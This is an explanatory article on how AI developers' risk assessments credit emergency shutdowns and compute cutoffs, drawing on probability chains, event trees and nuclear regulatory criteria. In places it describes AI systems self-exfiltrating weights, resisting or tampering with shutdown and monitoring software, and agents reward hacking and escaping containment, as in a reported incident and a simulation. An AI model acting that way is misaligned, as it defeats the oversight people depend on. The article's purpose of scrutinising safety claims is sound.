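# Counting emergency shutdown and compute cutoffs as risk reduction in frontier AI safety assessments

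## Risk cases, emergency measures and what it means to credit them

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and several of the companies that build them publish assessments of how much serious harm those models could cause. In these assessments, developers have to estimate how likely a model is to start doing something dangerous, and they may also consider how people would respond. If a model began breaking into other companies' computers, its developer could shut it down, or a cloud provider could cut off the machines it runs on, which would prevent some or all of the harm. A developer that has prepared for this can argue that its system poses less risk than the model's abilities alone suggest.

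The argument is respectable. Nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts all have emergency stops, and it would be odd to assess a reactor as though it had none. But an emergency stop reduces risk only if it works when needed, and anyone who claims a lower risk estimate because of one has to show that it would work.

### Risk cases

A risk case is a documented argument, with evidence, about how much risk an AI system poses in a stated setting. The most familiar kind is the safety case, which argues that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It also mentions "risk cases" in a narrower sense, as a method meant to replace safety cases. The UK Ministry of Defence reviewed that method and rejected it. In the broad sense, the term includes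 both safety cases and company risk reports, even a report that finds high risk.

A safety case starts from a claim about the system and breaks it into smaller claims, each with its own argument and evidence. It also lists "defeaters", the conditions under which an argument would fail. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) distinguishes a safety case from a risk model, which follows chains of events from a first cause to a harm and estimates how likely they are. These estimates can serve as evidence in the safety case. A claim about shutdown needs a risk model to estimate how often shutdown would come in time, and a safety case to defend that estimate against defeaters, such as staff missing an alarm.

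The developer usually writes the case. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets out how it produces its Risk Reports in a voluntary framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Staff experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with deployment and development. The board and a separate trust receive the decision afterwards. Their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway. Anthropic commits to publishing a report every three to six months. In its August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, from "very low" to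 "low". Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, also reported that the company had no plan to release a more powerful internal model.

External reviewers have a smaller role. The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model above a high capability threshold and withholds important information from the public, though the trust can request a review at other times. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted passages to an internal stress-testing team and to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2026) later reviewed one section of Anthropic's February 2026 report and published two versions of its review, one of the text as first received and one that anticipated changes to it. This section describes Anthropic's procedure most fully, but other companies have similar frameworks. According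 to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven have adopted them, and laws in California, New York and the European Union build on them.

The standard a shutdown plan has to meet depends on the decision at stake. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp. The case is written for a reader deciding whether to fund more work on the agent, so it argues only that someone could claim the agent is safe to deploy once the specified controls exist and the evidence is available. A shutdown plan that exists only on paper is enough for that funding decision, but not for a decision to switch the agent on.

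Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of frontier AI safety cases in general, which is that they focus on the moment of release. They point out that in aerospace, an engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is one step among many. They warn of "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a conclusion already reached. Shutdown plans are especially prone to this because a team can write one in an afternoon before release, and the system's daily operation won't show that the plan is out of date.

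### Credit and residual risk

Credit is the reduction in estimated risk that an assessor attributes to a measure. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all credited measures are counted, which Anthropic describes in its policy as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". If an assessor estimates the chance of a serious incident at 10 in 1,000 a year without the measure and 2 in 1,000 with it, the credit is 8 in 1,000 and the residual risk is 2 in 1,000.

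Three different claims tend to travel together under a phrase like "we can shut it down":

- A shutdown mechanism exists.
- The mechanism would work if someone triggered it.
- The mechanism lowers the estimated risk by a stated amount.

The claims that a shutdown mechanism exists, that it would work, and that it reduces risk by a stated amount each need different evidence. A design document or an inspection of the control panel is enough to show that the mechanism exists. Showing that it would work requires tests, preferably on the real system under realistic load. To estimate the risk reduction, an assessor also needs to know how the harm would unfold, how soon anyone would notice, and how much damage would already be irreversible. A shutdown that works every time deserves no credit against a harm that is complete before anyone detects it, but it may deserve a great deal against a slow one.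 Evidence that the shutdown works is therefore not enough to justify a lower risk estimate.

If a starting estimate of 10 in 1,000 comes from past experience in which staff stopped most incidents early, it already includes the benefit of stopping them, so crediting the shutdown plan would count that benefit twice.

Even a justified credit for an emergency measure only lowers the estimated risk. Someone else has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and METR (2025) noted in a comparison of company frameworks that there was no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk.

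### Emergency measures and always-on safeguards

An emergency measure is an intervention prepared in advance that does nothing until someone triggers it. Most protections around a commercial model instead act during ordinary use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, surveys the usual ones. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, run classifiers (programs that check what goes into and comes out of a model for dangerous material), and set access controls, which govern who may use a model and what it may connect to.

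The same kind of tool can be an always-on safeguard or an emergency measure, depending on when it acts. A filter that has run since launch is an always-on safeguard, while a stricter filter kept ready for use after an incident is an emergency measure. Similarly, monitoring runs all the time, but the decision to cut off a customer because of what it found is an emergency measure. Automatic shutdowns are slightly less clear because they fire when a reading crosses a limit, without anyone having to decide at the time. Still, someone had to choose the limit, and the shutdown does nothing until a reading crosses it.

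An assessor has to check claims about emergency measures differently from claims about always-on safeguards. An always-on safeguard produces a record every day, and testers can attack it as often as they like. An emergency measure is rarely used, so it leaves almost no record and the developer has to run drills to produce evidence. It also depends on other things working first. For example, a shutdown triggered by a monitor's alarm fails whenever the monitor fails.

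Safeguards in constant use also need checking. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. If a gap can last eleven months in a safeguard designed to act on every conversation, an assessor has good reason to ask for proof that an emergency measure is still connected to the systems it is meant to act on.

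### The range of emergency measures

"Shutdown" suggests one big switch. In practice a developer has a range of measures, and O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early account of it for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They took incident response in cybersecurity as their model and sorted the options into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use a model, restrictions on its capabilities, restrictions on what it may be used for, and shutdown. Shutdown itself runs from taking a model off the market, through cutting the power to the machines that host it, to destroying the model. Their table deals with models already in customers' hands, so it does not list halting a training run or isolating a network. Both matter when the danger arises on the developer's own computers. With those two added,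 the main steps from narrow to drastic are these:

- Suspending an account ends one customer's use of the model and leaves it answering everyone else, including the same person under another name.
- Restricting a capability, for instance by taking away the model's access to the web, removes one function and leaves the model running with all its others.
- Withdrawing a model from the market ends customers' access to it, while copies that the developer uses internally go on working.
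- Halting training stops the model from changing any further but leaves earlier saved versions, and any copies already in use, untouched.
- Isolating a network cuts the traffic between a group of machines and the outside world, and the programs on those machines keep running.
- Powering down a data centre stops every program in the building but does nothing about copies elsewhere, and the model's files remain on the disks, ready to start again.

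The last two are compute cutoffs, emergency measures that remove the chips, power, network or cloud account on which an AI system runs. Unlike with the other measures, a cloud provider such as Microsoft or Amazon may be able to enforce the shutdown as well as the developer can, because most large deployments run on clusters that cloud companies own, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

Each step down the list adds safety but also causes more disruption, which makes people slower to take it. O'Brien and colleagues expect a full shutdown to break the products that customers have built on a model, and in some industries to put lives at risk. They cite two quick withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for anyone to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that companies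 would be as ready to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on, and Tay and Galactica are poor evidence that they would.

In one of the report's invented scenarios, a narrow measure falls short. At one in the morning, a week after its release, an AI model starts giving answers unrelated to what users asked. A single running copy, which a user has told to develop an antiviral drug, is diverting other copies to its own project. An automatic limit suspends service for everyone except a short list of essential customers, but those customers keep getting stray answers. By five the security team has concluded that someone has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the response plan and orders an emergency shutdown without further permission. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself was responsible. The scenario is a planning exercise,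 not evidence of how a real company would perform, but it shows that the plan needed a fallback for when the first restriction failed and permission for a junior person to act before anyone understood the cause.

These measures work only if the developer, or someone else along the chain, still controls access to the model. IAPS states on its page for the report that the work does not apply to open-source models, for which such restrictions are "largely unenforceable". The same limit applies to stolen models and to self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to computers its developer does not control. Every measure on the list, including shutting down the data centre, may have no effect on those copies.

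### A developer claims credit

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on rented computers, and the agent can read and change much of the company's software. In its risk case, the company estimates a 10 in 1,000 chance that the agent would seriously damage another organisation's systems in the coming year if nobody intervened. Under the company's shutdown plan, monitoring software raises an alarm, an engineer on duty checks it, and a single command stops the agent. The company estimates that this plan lowers the chance to 2 in 1,000.

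The plan may be a good one. So far, though, the company has described a mechanism and attached a number to it, and the number claims that the plan would prevent four serious incidents out of five. An assessor would want to ask:

- Does it work? When did staff last give the command on the live system, and did everything stop?
- Does it work in time? How long do the alarm, the engineer's check and the command take together, and how much damage could the agent do in the meantime?
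- Does it stop every copy, including test versions, jobs the agent has started on other machines, and anything already outside the company's control?
- Does the engineer have the authority to give the command alone at three in the morning, knowing that it will halt the company's work and that the alarm may be false?
- Would it still work against a system that interferes? The agent can change much of the company's software, and the monitor and the shutdown command are software too.

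## Calculating how much risk an emergency shutdown removes

The company with the coding agent claimed that its shutdown plan cuts the yearly chance of serious damage from 10 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. To check that claim, an assessor can split the risk into three factors:

Risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm × unmitigated fraction

The probability of occurrence is the chance that the AI system starts doing something dangerous during the period under review. Expected harm is the average damage that would follow if nobody intervened. The unmitigated fraction is the share of that harm that the measures would fail to prevent, from 0 if they prevent all of it to 1 if they prevent none. Anthropic factors misalignment risk this way in its August 2026 report. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as an "accounting identity", or true by definition, but doubts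 that anyone can measure the factors.

A shutdown plan can lower the risk estimate only through the last factor, the unmitigated fraction, which is the share of the harm that still occurs with the plan in place. The plan does nothing until something has gone wrong, so it doesn't make the first dangerous action less likely. (A developer could argue that an AI system would hold back if it expected staff to stop it, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.) The plan also doesn't change how much harm would occur if nobody intervened. If the harm per incident stays the same, claiming that the plan cuts risk from 10 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 means claiming an unmitigated fraction of 0.2.

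That fraction is a share of harm, which can be very different from a share of incidents. If nine incidents would each cause $1 million of damage and a tenth would cause $91 million, a shutdown that stops only the nine smaller ones stops 90% of the incidents but prevents 9% of the harm. This could easily happen, because an agent capable of doing the most damage may also be the hardest to catch.

### From detection to a lasting stop

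A shutdown prevents harm only if four things happen in order. The developer detects the danger in time, someone decides to act, the shutdown stops all copies of the system, and the system stays stopped. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is:

P(detected in time) × P(decision, given detection) × P(all copies stop, given the decision) × P(stays stopped, given that all copies stopped)

Each term in the chain is a conditional probability. For the shutdown command, it is the probability that the command works given that an agent has misbehaved for long enough to set off an alarm. A company that tests the command on a quiet day, after warning its engineers, measures how often it works under those easier conditions. The two rates could be very different if the agent has started jobs on other machines by the time the alarm goes off, or if there is a common-cause failure, where one event disables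 several safeguards at once.

The last two links can each fail in ways that a simple test would miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes failing to execute a control action from executing it improperly or at the wrong time. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers containment that temporarily holds off a rogue AI without ending its attempts to usurp human authority, and a shutdown with only that effect would satisfy the third link but not the fourth.

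Suppose, for illustration, that the four probabilities are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. Their product is 0.41, so the shutdown would fail more often than it worked, even though three of the probabilities are fairly high. The table shows the result of raising one probability to 1 while leaving the others unchanged.

| Link | Assumed probability | Chain succeeds if this link is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Detected in time | 0.60 | 68% |
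| Decision taken | 0.80 | 51% |
| All copies stop | 0.90 | 46% |
| Stays stopped | 0.95 | 43% |

Making the shutdown command flawless would raise the chain's chance of success from 41% to 46%, while improving detection from 0.6 to 0.9 would raise it to 62%. Perfecting a link divides the chain's chance of success by that link's current value, so perfecting the weakest link helps most. The command is the easiest link to test, so a risk case may contain a lot of evidence about the command and very little about detection, which matters more.

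So far the example assumes that a successful shutdown prevents all of the harm. If 30% of the harm is done before the shutdown, even a perfect shutdown prevents only 70% of it. The chain's 41% chance of working then reduces the risk by only 29% (0.41 × 0.7), leaving an unmitigated fraction of 0.71. For the coding agent, the risk would fall from 10 in 1,000 to the equivalent of about 7 in 1,000, whereas the company claimed 2 in 1,000. Even with no early harm, each of the four links would have to work about 95% of the time to justify the company's figure. With 30% of the harm done early, no chain could justify it, because the figure requires an 80% reduction and a shutdown could provide at most 70%.

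The detection figure may itself combine several chances to catch an agent, since the agent might have to make several attempts before it does real damage. If a monitor catches each attempt with probability 0.2, and its misses are independent, it catches at least one of four with probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's August report relies partly on this kind of repetition. But if the monitor misses an attempt because it doesn't recognise that kind of behaviour, it will miss similar attempts too, and the chance of detection stays close to that of a single attempt.

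### Event trees and probabilistic risk assessment

The chain describes the one path on which everything works. An event tree includes the other paths too. It starts from an initiating event, here the agent's first dangerous action, and branches wherever a safeguard can work or fail. With the same four probabilities, 1,000 such events would end like this:

- In 400, nobody detects the danger in time.
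- In 120, staff detect it but don't decide to shut the system down.
- In 48, they order a shutdown but some copies keep running.
- In 22, every copy stops but the system later starts again.
- In 410, the system stops and stays stopped.

An assessor who has drawn the tree can estimate the harm for each ending separately, whereas the simple chain gives every failure zero credit. The harm may be smaller in the 120 cases where staff knew about the danger and did nothing than in the 400 where nobody knew, because staff who knew could still have warned the other organisation.

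A fault tree starts with an unwanted outcome, such as copies of the model still running after the shutdown command, and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Analysts can use an event tree to estimate how a danger would unfold, but a fault tree is better for finding out why a particular step fails as often as it does.

Both are standard techniques in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely and how severe accidents are by following the sequences of events that lead to them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's rise to the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers now use it to estimate the probability of sequences that damage a reactor's core.

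Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the approach to AI. They calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of events that start a harmful sequence, the probability that the whole sequence then occurs, and the resulting harm. AI has no accident record comparable to aviation's, so they ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each probability. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from every range and combines them, producing a spread of possible risks instead of a single figure.

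Splitting a risk into many steps may not improve the final estimate. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on, but *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, another LessWrong post, questions whether that benefit is lost when the answers are recombined. The post cites a textbook that favours splitting, based on studies from 1988 to 1996, but cautions that those studies may not apply to this kind of model. Murray and colleagues similarly warn that, when safety cases are quantified, high confidence in the overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every part, and that simple ways of combining the parts often wrongly assume they are independent.

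Wisakanto and colleagues have a more basic worry about borrowing risk methods from older industries. To assess a power grid, engineers list its generators, transformers and breakers and combine their known failure rates. A neural network doesn't divide into components like these, and an AI system can fail in ways that nobody included in the fault tree. But much of a shutdown plan relies on things like pagers, passwords and power switches, which have ordinary failure rates. The older methods suit these parts well, as long as the AI system can't act on them.

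### A simulation of agents escaping containment

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ozer, Erenay and Berber (2026), in *Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure*, built a Monte Carlo model of this kind of incident. Their model counts an incident only if five events all happen:

- Reward hacking: the agent takes a prohibited shortcut to a better score.
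- Containment escape: it finds a path out of the environment it was supposed to stay in.
- Usable access: that path gives it credentials or authority it can use.
- Persistence: it keeps the access for long enough to carry on.
- Detection failure: monitoring and authorisation checks don't stop it before it affects someone outside.

The probabilities of these events come from seven inputs, each between 0 and 1. Three describe the situation (the agent's capability, the pressure to score well and the difficulty of the task), and four describe the strength of the controls (isolation, credentials, monitoring and authorisation). For each run, the computer draws the inputs at random from distributions in which weak controls average about 0.29 and strong ones about 0.8. Five equations then turn the inputs into the five probabilities. Ozer and colleagues chose the distributions and the equations' weights,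 and they state that all of these parameters are assumptions, none of them fitted to data from OpenAI, Hugging Face or any other real deployment.

Ozer and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times for each of four sets of controls. With weak controls, 2.498% of runs ended in an incident. Strong network isolation alone reduced this to 1.868%, and strong monitoring alone to 1.093%. With all four controls strong, 0.301% did, a reduction of 88% from the weak controls. They then randomly changed every weight in the equations by up to 25% in either direction and repeated the comparison 300 times. The full set of controls had the lowest incident rate every time, and the reduction ranged from 73.9% to 98.3%.

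This robustness test was bound to rank the full set of controls best, barring random noise. In the equations, every control lowers the risk as it gets stronger, changing a weight by 25% can't reverse that, and the full set has the strongest version of all four controls. The test does give some idea of how much the size of the reduction depends on the exact weights, but nobody measured the weights it starts from. The 95% interval around the first result, 2.401% to 2.595%, is narrow only because the computer ran the model so many times. It covers random sampling error but not the much larger uncertainty about whether the model is right.

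Ozer and colleagues also compare their results with an experiment in which language models tampered with their own rewards in 45 of 32,768 trials, or 0.137%. They argue that their range is at least not wrong by orders of magnitude. But their weak-controls figure is about eighteen times as high, and, as they acknowledge, the experiment was designed to create opportunities for tampering. The experiment therefore offers little support for any particular number in their model.

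The simulation illustrates how gains at several stages multiply. It can't provide even a rough estimate of how much risk reduction to credit to shutdown, because none of its five events is a person deciding to shut the system down or a command that might fail. The closest event is persistence, which a developer could cut short by quickly revoking the agent's access.

### Counting the same monitor twice

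A developer can double count a benefit by starting from a risk estimate that already reflects past interventions, or by crediting the same monitoring both as prevention and as the trigger for shutdown.

Suppose the company with the coding agent believes its monitor would catch 60% of incidents early, so it lowers the probability of occurrence from 10 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. It then applies the shutdown chain's 41% success rate and arrives at 2.4 in 1,000, close to its original claim. But the 41% already includes the same 60% chance of detection. The remaining 4 in 1,000 are the incidents the monitor missed, so the probability of detecting them is close to zero unless some other alarm exists. The shutdown will therefore hardly ever happen, and the residual risk stays near 4 in 1,000.

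Ozer and colleagues' model shows how double counting can enter a risk calculation. Monitoring strength affects two of the model's five events, persistence and detection failure. With the other inputs at their weak-controls averages, moving monitoring from weak to strong lowers the probability of persistence from about 32% to 22%, and that of detection failure from about 75% to 49%. Each is a cut of roughly a third, and together they account for the drop of more than half in the simulated incident rate. This is correct if monitoring does two separate jobs. But if the agent loses its access because staff saw an alarm, and the same alarm also counts as the detection, the model counts one event twice and the true reduction is closer to a third.

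Developers can avoid the problem by defining one initiating event and classifying each measure by whether it acts before or after that event. If the initiating event is the agent's first dangerous action, a filter that blocks the action lowers the probability that the event occurs, and an alarm that responds to the action lowers the unmitigated fraction. A measure that does both can count toward both figures, provided that developers estimate its effect on the unmitigated fraction from cases where it failed to prevent the event.

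Sorting the measures this way doesn't help when a developer uses one monitor as evidence for two different factors. The developer may conclude from a year without alarms that dangerous behaviour is rare, and from the same monitor that staff would catch such behaviour if it occurred. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes arguments of both kinds in Anthropic's report. If the monitor can't detect the behaviour in question, a year without alarms is no evidence that the behaviour is rare, and the probability of detection is close to zero. Both errors make the system look safer than it is, even though the arithmetic is correct.

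### When a verbal grade is more defensible

Murray and colleagues give a good reason to prefer numbers. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, a reviewer can tell that the model was wrong. A prediction that damage will increase "significantly" is much harder to refute. Using numbers also makes disagreements more specific, such as whether the probability of detection is 0.6 or 0.3.

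Single-figure estimates are misleading when the inputs are too uncertain to support them. Suppose the assessor puts the probability of detecting the problem between 0.3 and 0.9, of deciding to shut down between 0.5 and 0.95, of carrying out the shutdown between 0.7 and 0.98, and of the system staying stopped between 0.8 and 0.99. The overall probability of success could then be anywhere from 8% to 83%. The extremes are unlikely, since all four probabilities would have to fall at the same end of their ranges, but reporting "41%" would still suggest more certainty than the assessor has. A range can also be wrong if the assessor assumes that a safeguard is running when it isn't, as in the case of Anthropic's classifiers reported by The Next Web.

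Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a compromise in which likelihood and severity are placed in broad bands, such as one for each order of magnitude. To lower a risk by an order of magnitude, a shutdown has to prevent 90% of the expected harm. Even if no harm occurs before the shutdown, each of the four links would have to work about 97% of the time. A plan that prevents 29% or 41% of the expected harm would usually leave the risk in the same band. That seems fair when the plan's success rate is largely guesswork, but it would undervalue a modest reduction that a developer had measured well.

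When even a probability range would be a guess, the assessor can grade each step of a shutdown as strong, moderate or weak. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, similarly maps how a hazard could lead to harm step by step, without claiming to quantify it. If detection is weak, the whole chain is weak, however reliable the shutdown command is, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest term. An assessment can also reasonably combine numbers and grades. A developer that has run hundreds of realistic drills can give a number for execution and a grade for the chance of detecting behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

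A verbal risk rating needs as much evidence as a number. Anthropic says its Risk Reports "quantify risk", but its overall rating for misalignment risk is the word "low". Its February 2026 report rated the risk from AI automating research and development "very low", and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. A developer that uses such ratings ought to explain what each one means and what evidence would change it, so that reviewers can test it.

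Some requirements don't depend on a probability. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that detection and intervention must be faster than the AI system for any action that affects safety. If they aren't, the developer's controls must slow the system down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up. The paper also proposes that if other software depends on an AI system so heavily that nobody can safely switch it off, the system must stop taking safety-relevant actions until shutdown is possible again. An assessor can check both requirements without knowing how often the AI system will misbehave, but can't work out from a pass how much to subtract from the risk estimate.

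## Evidence that an emergency measure is feasible and reliable

An assessor who uses the shutdown chain needs a probability for each link, and a developer's confidence isn't enough evidence for one. Nuclear regulators have similarly had to decide, for decades, what evidence would let a rarely used measure count towards a plant's safety. The measures plants rely on include emergency actions that staff carry out by hand during a fire, and pumps and generators that stay in storage until an accident has begun.

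### From fire barriers to manual actions

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the criteria for manual actions in October 2007 in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852). The criteria grew out of a problem with fire barriers. In 1975, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant damaged the cables of safety systems that backed each other up. The NRC responded in 1980 with rules for keeping such systems apart, for example with a barrier that withstands fire for three hours. In the early 1990s, it became clear that Thermo-Lag, a barrier material many plants had used, wouldn't last as long as the rules required.

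Some plants didn't replace it. Instead, they planned to send operators to work valves and switches by hand during a fire, and they didn't ask for approval. In 2002, the NRC told the industry that these unapproved actions broke the rules. A representative of the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade body, replied that plants used manual actions widely and believed that past practice and existing guidance allowed them.

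The NRC accepted that manual actions could be safe under certain conditions and drafted criteria for them. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, opposed the 2003 draft. The NRC began to write the criteria into its regulations but gave up because the change wouldn't have reduced the number of exemption requests by much. Instead, it published the criteria as a reference guide for the staff who review those requests.

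The plants had replaced a wall that works on its own with an action that people have to perform. An AI developer does the same if it relaxes an always-on safeguard because it can shut the model down.

The guide leads to a yes-or-no decision, not a failure probability. Even an action that meets every criterion may not comply with the fire regulations, because the plant must also maintain other protections, such as fire detection and automatic sprinklers. The criteria are therefore most useful for deciding whether an emergency measure deserves any credit.

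### Feasible and reliable actions

The NRC calls an action feasible if a plant has shown that people can complete it in the time available. Succeeding once in three attempts is enough. Reliability is a stricter standard that many feasible actions don't meet. It requires that different crews can repeat the action with a high success rate, under conditions that vary as they would in real life.

If a shutdown command stops every copy in only one of three tests, the developer can truthfully say it has shown that it can shut the system down, but the command's failure on demand (the probability that it doesn't work when someone triggers it) is about two in three. Replacing the assumed 0.9 chance of success for that link with one in three would cut the whole shutdown chain's chance of success from 41% to 15%.

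Both kinds of evidence depend on when timing starts. The NRC measures the time available from the cue, such as an alarm, to the point where failing to act has consequences. With an AI system, the cue may come long after the trouble began, so it is safer to measure the time available from the first dangerous action to the point where stopping no longer prevents the harm. The time required then has to include detection, the decision and the shutdown. If an agent misbehaves for a day before anyone notices, a developer that starts timing at the alarm leaves out that day.

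### Applying the nuclear criteria to an AI shutdown

A nuclear reviewer first checks whether operators would have enough time to act. The plant calculates how long they would have, then runs a demonstration to measure how long they take to recognise the problem, collect their equipment, walk to the right place, act and confirm the result. The time available must exceed the demonstrated time by some margin, because a demonstration leaves out much of what happens in a fire, such as smoke, water on the floor, a locked door or a stiff handwheel. Results from a 2004 expert panel suggested that allowing twice the demonstrated time would reasonably cover these uncertainties, though the NRC doesn't require that figure in every case.

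An AI developer needs to know whether a realistic drill leaves enough time to deal with problems such as an expired password or an engineer who doesn't answer the phone. If the developer adopted the panel's margin, a shutdown that takes 20 minutes in a drill would earn credit only against harms that take at least 40 minutes to become irreversible. The amount of analysis should also depend on the time available. The NRC expects only a simple justification when there are several hours to complete a simple action. It expects much more rigour when the action is complicated and there are tens of minutes at most, and it warns that a yes-or-no judgement may not be possible in that case.

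Reviewers also check whether operators can reach and use the equipment they need. They check the route in and out for heat, smoke, radiation and poor lighting, and they check that the fire can't disable the equipment. For example, a fire can cause electrical faults that drive a motorised valve so hard that nobody can turn it by hand afterwards, which would defeat a plan that relies on doing so. Keys, ladders and other tools also have to be in a known, fixed place. A similar check for an AI incident would be whether an engineer could reach the shutdown command if the company's login system had failed. The developer might need a spare security key kept in a safe and a laptop that has never joined the company's network.

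Operators need instruments to work out which action to take, to guide them while they take it, and to confirm that it worked. If a valve closes by mistake and the coolant level falls, the level gauge alone doesn't show which valve is responsible. An alarm about an AI agent could be just as vague, so the engineer would also need a way to identify the agent and the machines it was using, and to confirm afterwards that it had stopped. Reviewers check radios and other communications too, because people in different parts of a plant may have to act in a set order. A developer that needs its cloud provider's help has to know whom to call, and whether the phone line or chat service would still work in an emergency.

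The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects written procedures for all manual actions, partly because a fire can produce conflicting signals. Inspectors check that operators don't have to study the instructions at length before acting. An AI developer should similarly be able to show that its procedure states what evidence justifies a shutdown and which commands to give, clearly enough for an engineer under pressure to follow.

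Staffing is easy to overlook. A plant needs enough trained people on every shift, and anyone who has to perform a manual action during a fire, such as closing valves, can't also serve in the fire brigade or have other duties. At an AI company, the engineer who knows an agent best may be needed to shut it down, investigate the incident and call affected customers at the same time. Someone else needs to be able to stop the agent if that engineer is busy.

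Everyone who might have to act also needs training, including practice for when events don't follow the expected sequence. For a shutdown, an assessor could ask whether every engineer on the rota has practised giving the command, or only the one who wrote it.

The last criterion, demonstration, tests all of these together. The plant picks at least one established crew at random to perform the action with minimum staffing and the equipment and procedures that would be available in a fire. If the crew can't finish in time, the plant has to change the action, show that it had underestimated the time available, or find another form of protection. Afterwards, simple actions may need only regular training, but complex ones, such as those with ambiguous alarms or several people acting in sequence, need repeated demonstrations. Many AI shutdowns would count as complex. The equivalent for an AI developer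 would be to have a randomly chosen team respond to a realistic alarm by stopping the live system and confirming that it has stopped.

Meeting the criteria can take a lot of work. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's evaluation based on the guide, is 98 pages long. It includes estimates of how quickly smoke detectors respond, photographs of the equipment that operators would handle, and floor plans of the areas where a fire might start.

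### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The NRC lets plants deal with uncertainty by making pessimistic assumptions, for instance that a fire immediately destroys everything in a room while the detectors respond late. Unlike a fire, an AI system could resist being stopped. It could cause failures in several places at once and choose when to do it, so a list of ordinary accidents wouldn't include the worst case. A developer could still use this method by assuming that the agent has already tampered with everything it has permission to change. The plan for the company's coding agent would then deserve credit only if it worked without any software that the agent can change.

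The time available to respond is also harder to calculate for an AI system. Engineers can use the physics of a reactor to work out how long operators have before the loss of a pump causes damage. No comparable calculation exists for an AI agent, whose speed depends on its abilities, the number of copies and the defences of whatever it is attacking. It is also less clear what state the response must reach. Reactor operators responding to a fire aim for "hot shutdown", a defined state in which the reactor is no longer running and they can keep it safe. Stopping an AI agent is not an equivalent end point, because it doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as stealing passwords or installing programs on other machines.

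The nuclear criteria are therefore more useful for refusing credit than for granting it. A shutdown command that nobody can reach during an incident deserves no credit, whether or not the AI system is hostile. But a shutdown that meets every criterion may still fail if the system interferes with it.

### The dispute over portable equipment

After the 2011 Fukushima Daiichi accident, nuclear plants around the world prepared portable, commercially available equipment for accidents more severe than their designs allowed for, an approach called FLEX in the United States. Plants were often not required to include this equipment in their probabilistic risk assessments, but the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) reported that many saw value in doing so because it would make the assessments more accurate and let plants claim credit for the extra safety margin. The Nuclear Energy Institute's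 *Maximizing the Benefit of Portable Equipment* recommends using the equipment in regulatory programmes based on risk estimates, to increase safety and reduce operating costs.

Before it published its industry guide, NEI 16-06, NEI wrote white papers proposing ways to count the equipment. One paper offered a partly numerical method as an initial framework for near-term decisions. The NRC (2015) responded with staff comments that asked for much more detail. The staff thought the industry should generally submit a new method like this for formal review, with a description of the plants it covers, how they are set up and exactly how the method works. The method would also have to consider how the event that caused the accident would affect moving, connecting and running the equipment. For example, an earthquake that knocks out a plant's permanent pumps might also block the road from the storage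 building. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2016) listed a six-hour workshop on the staff's comments for March.

It was difficult to estimate how often the equipment would fail because, as NEI's *Optimizing FLEX Equipment Preventive Maintenance Strategies* acknowledges, the industry had no large body of history with it. The industry set the first maintenance schedules by combining an analysis of how the equipment might fail with information from manufacturers and the experience of outside emergency organisations. Plants then had to pool their test results to adjust the schedules.

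If a plant used the failure rates of its permanent pumps for its portable ones, it would leave out two sources of failure. A portable pump may have spent years in storage, and someone has to move and connect it before it can run.

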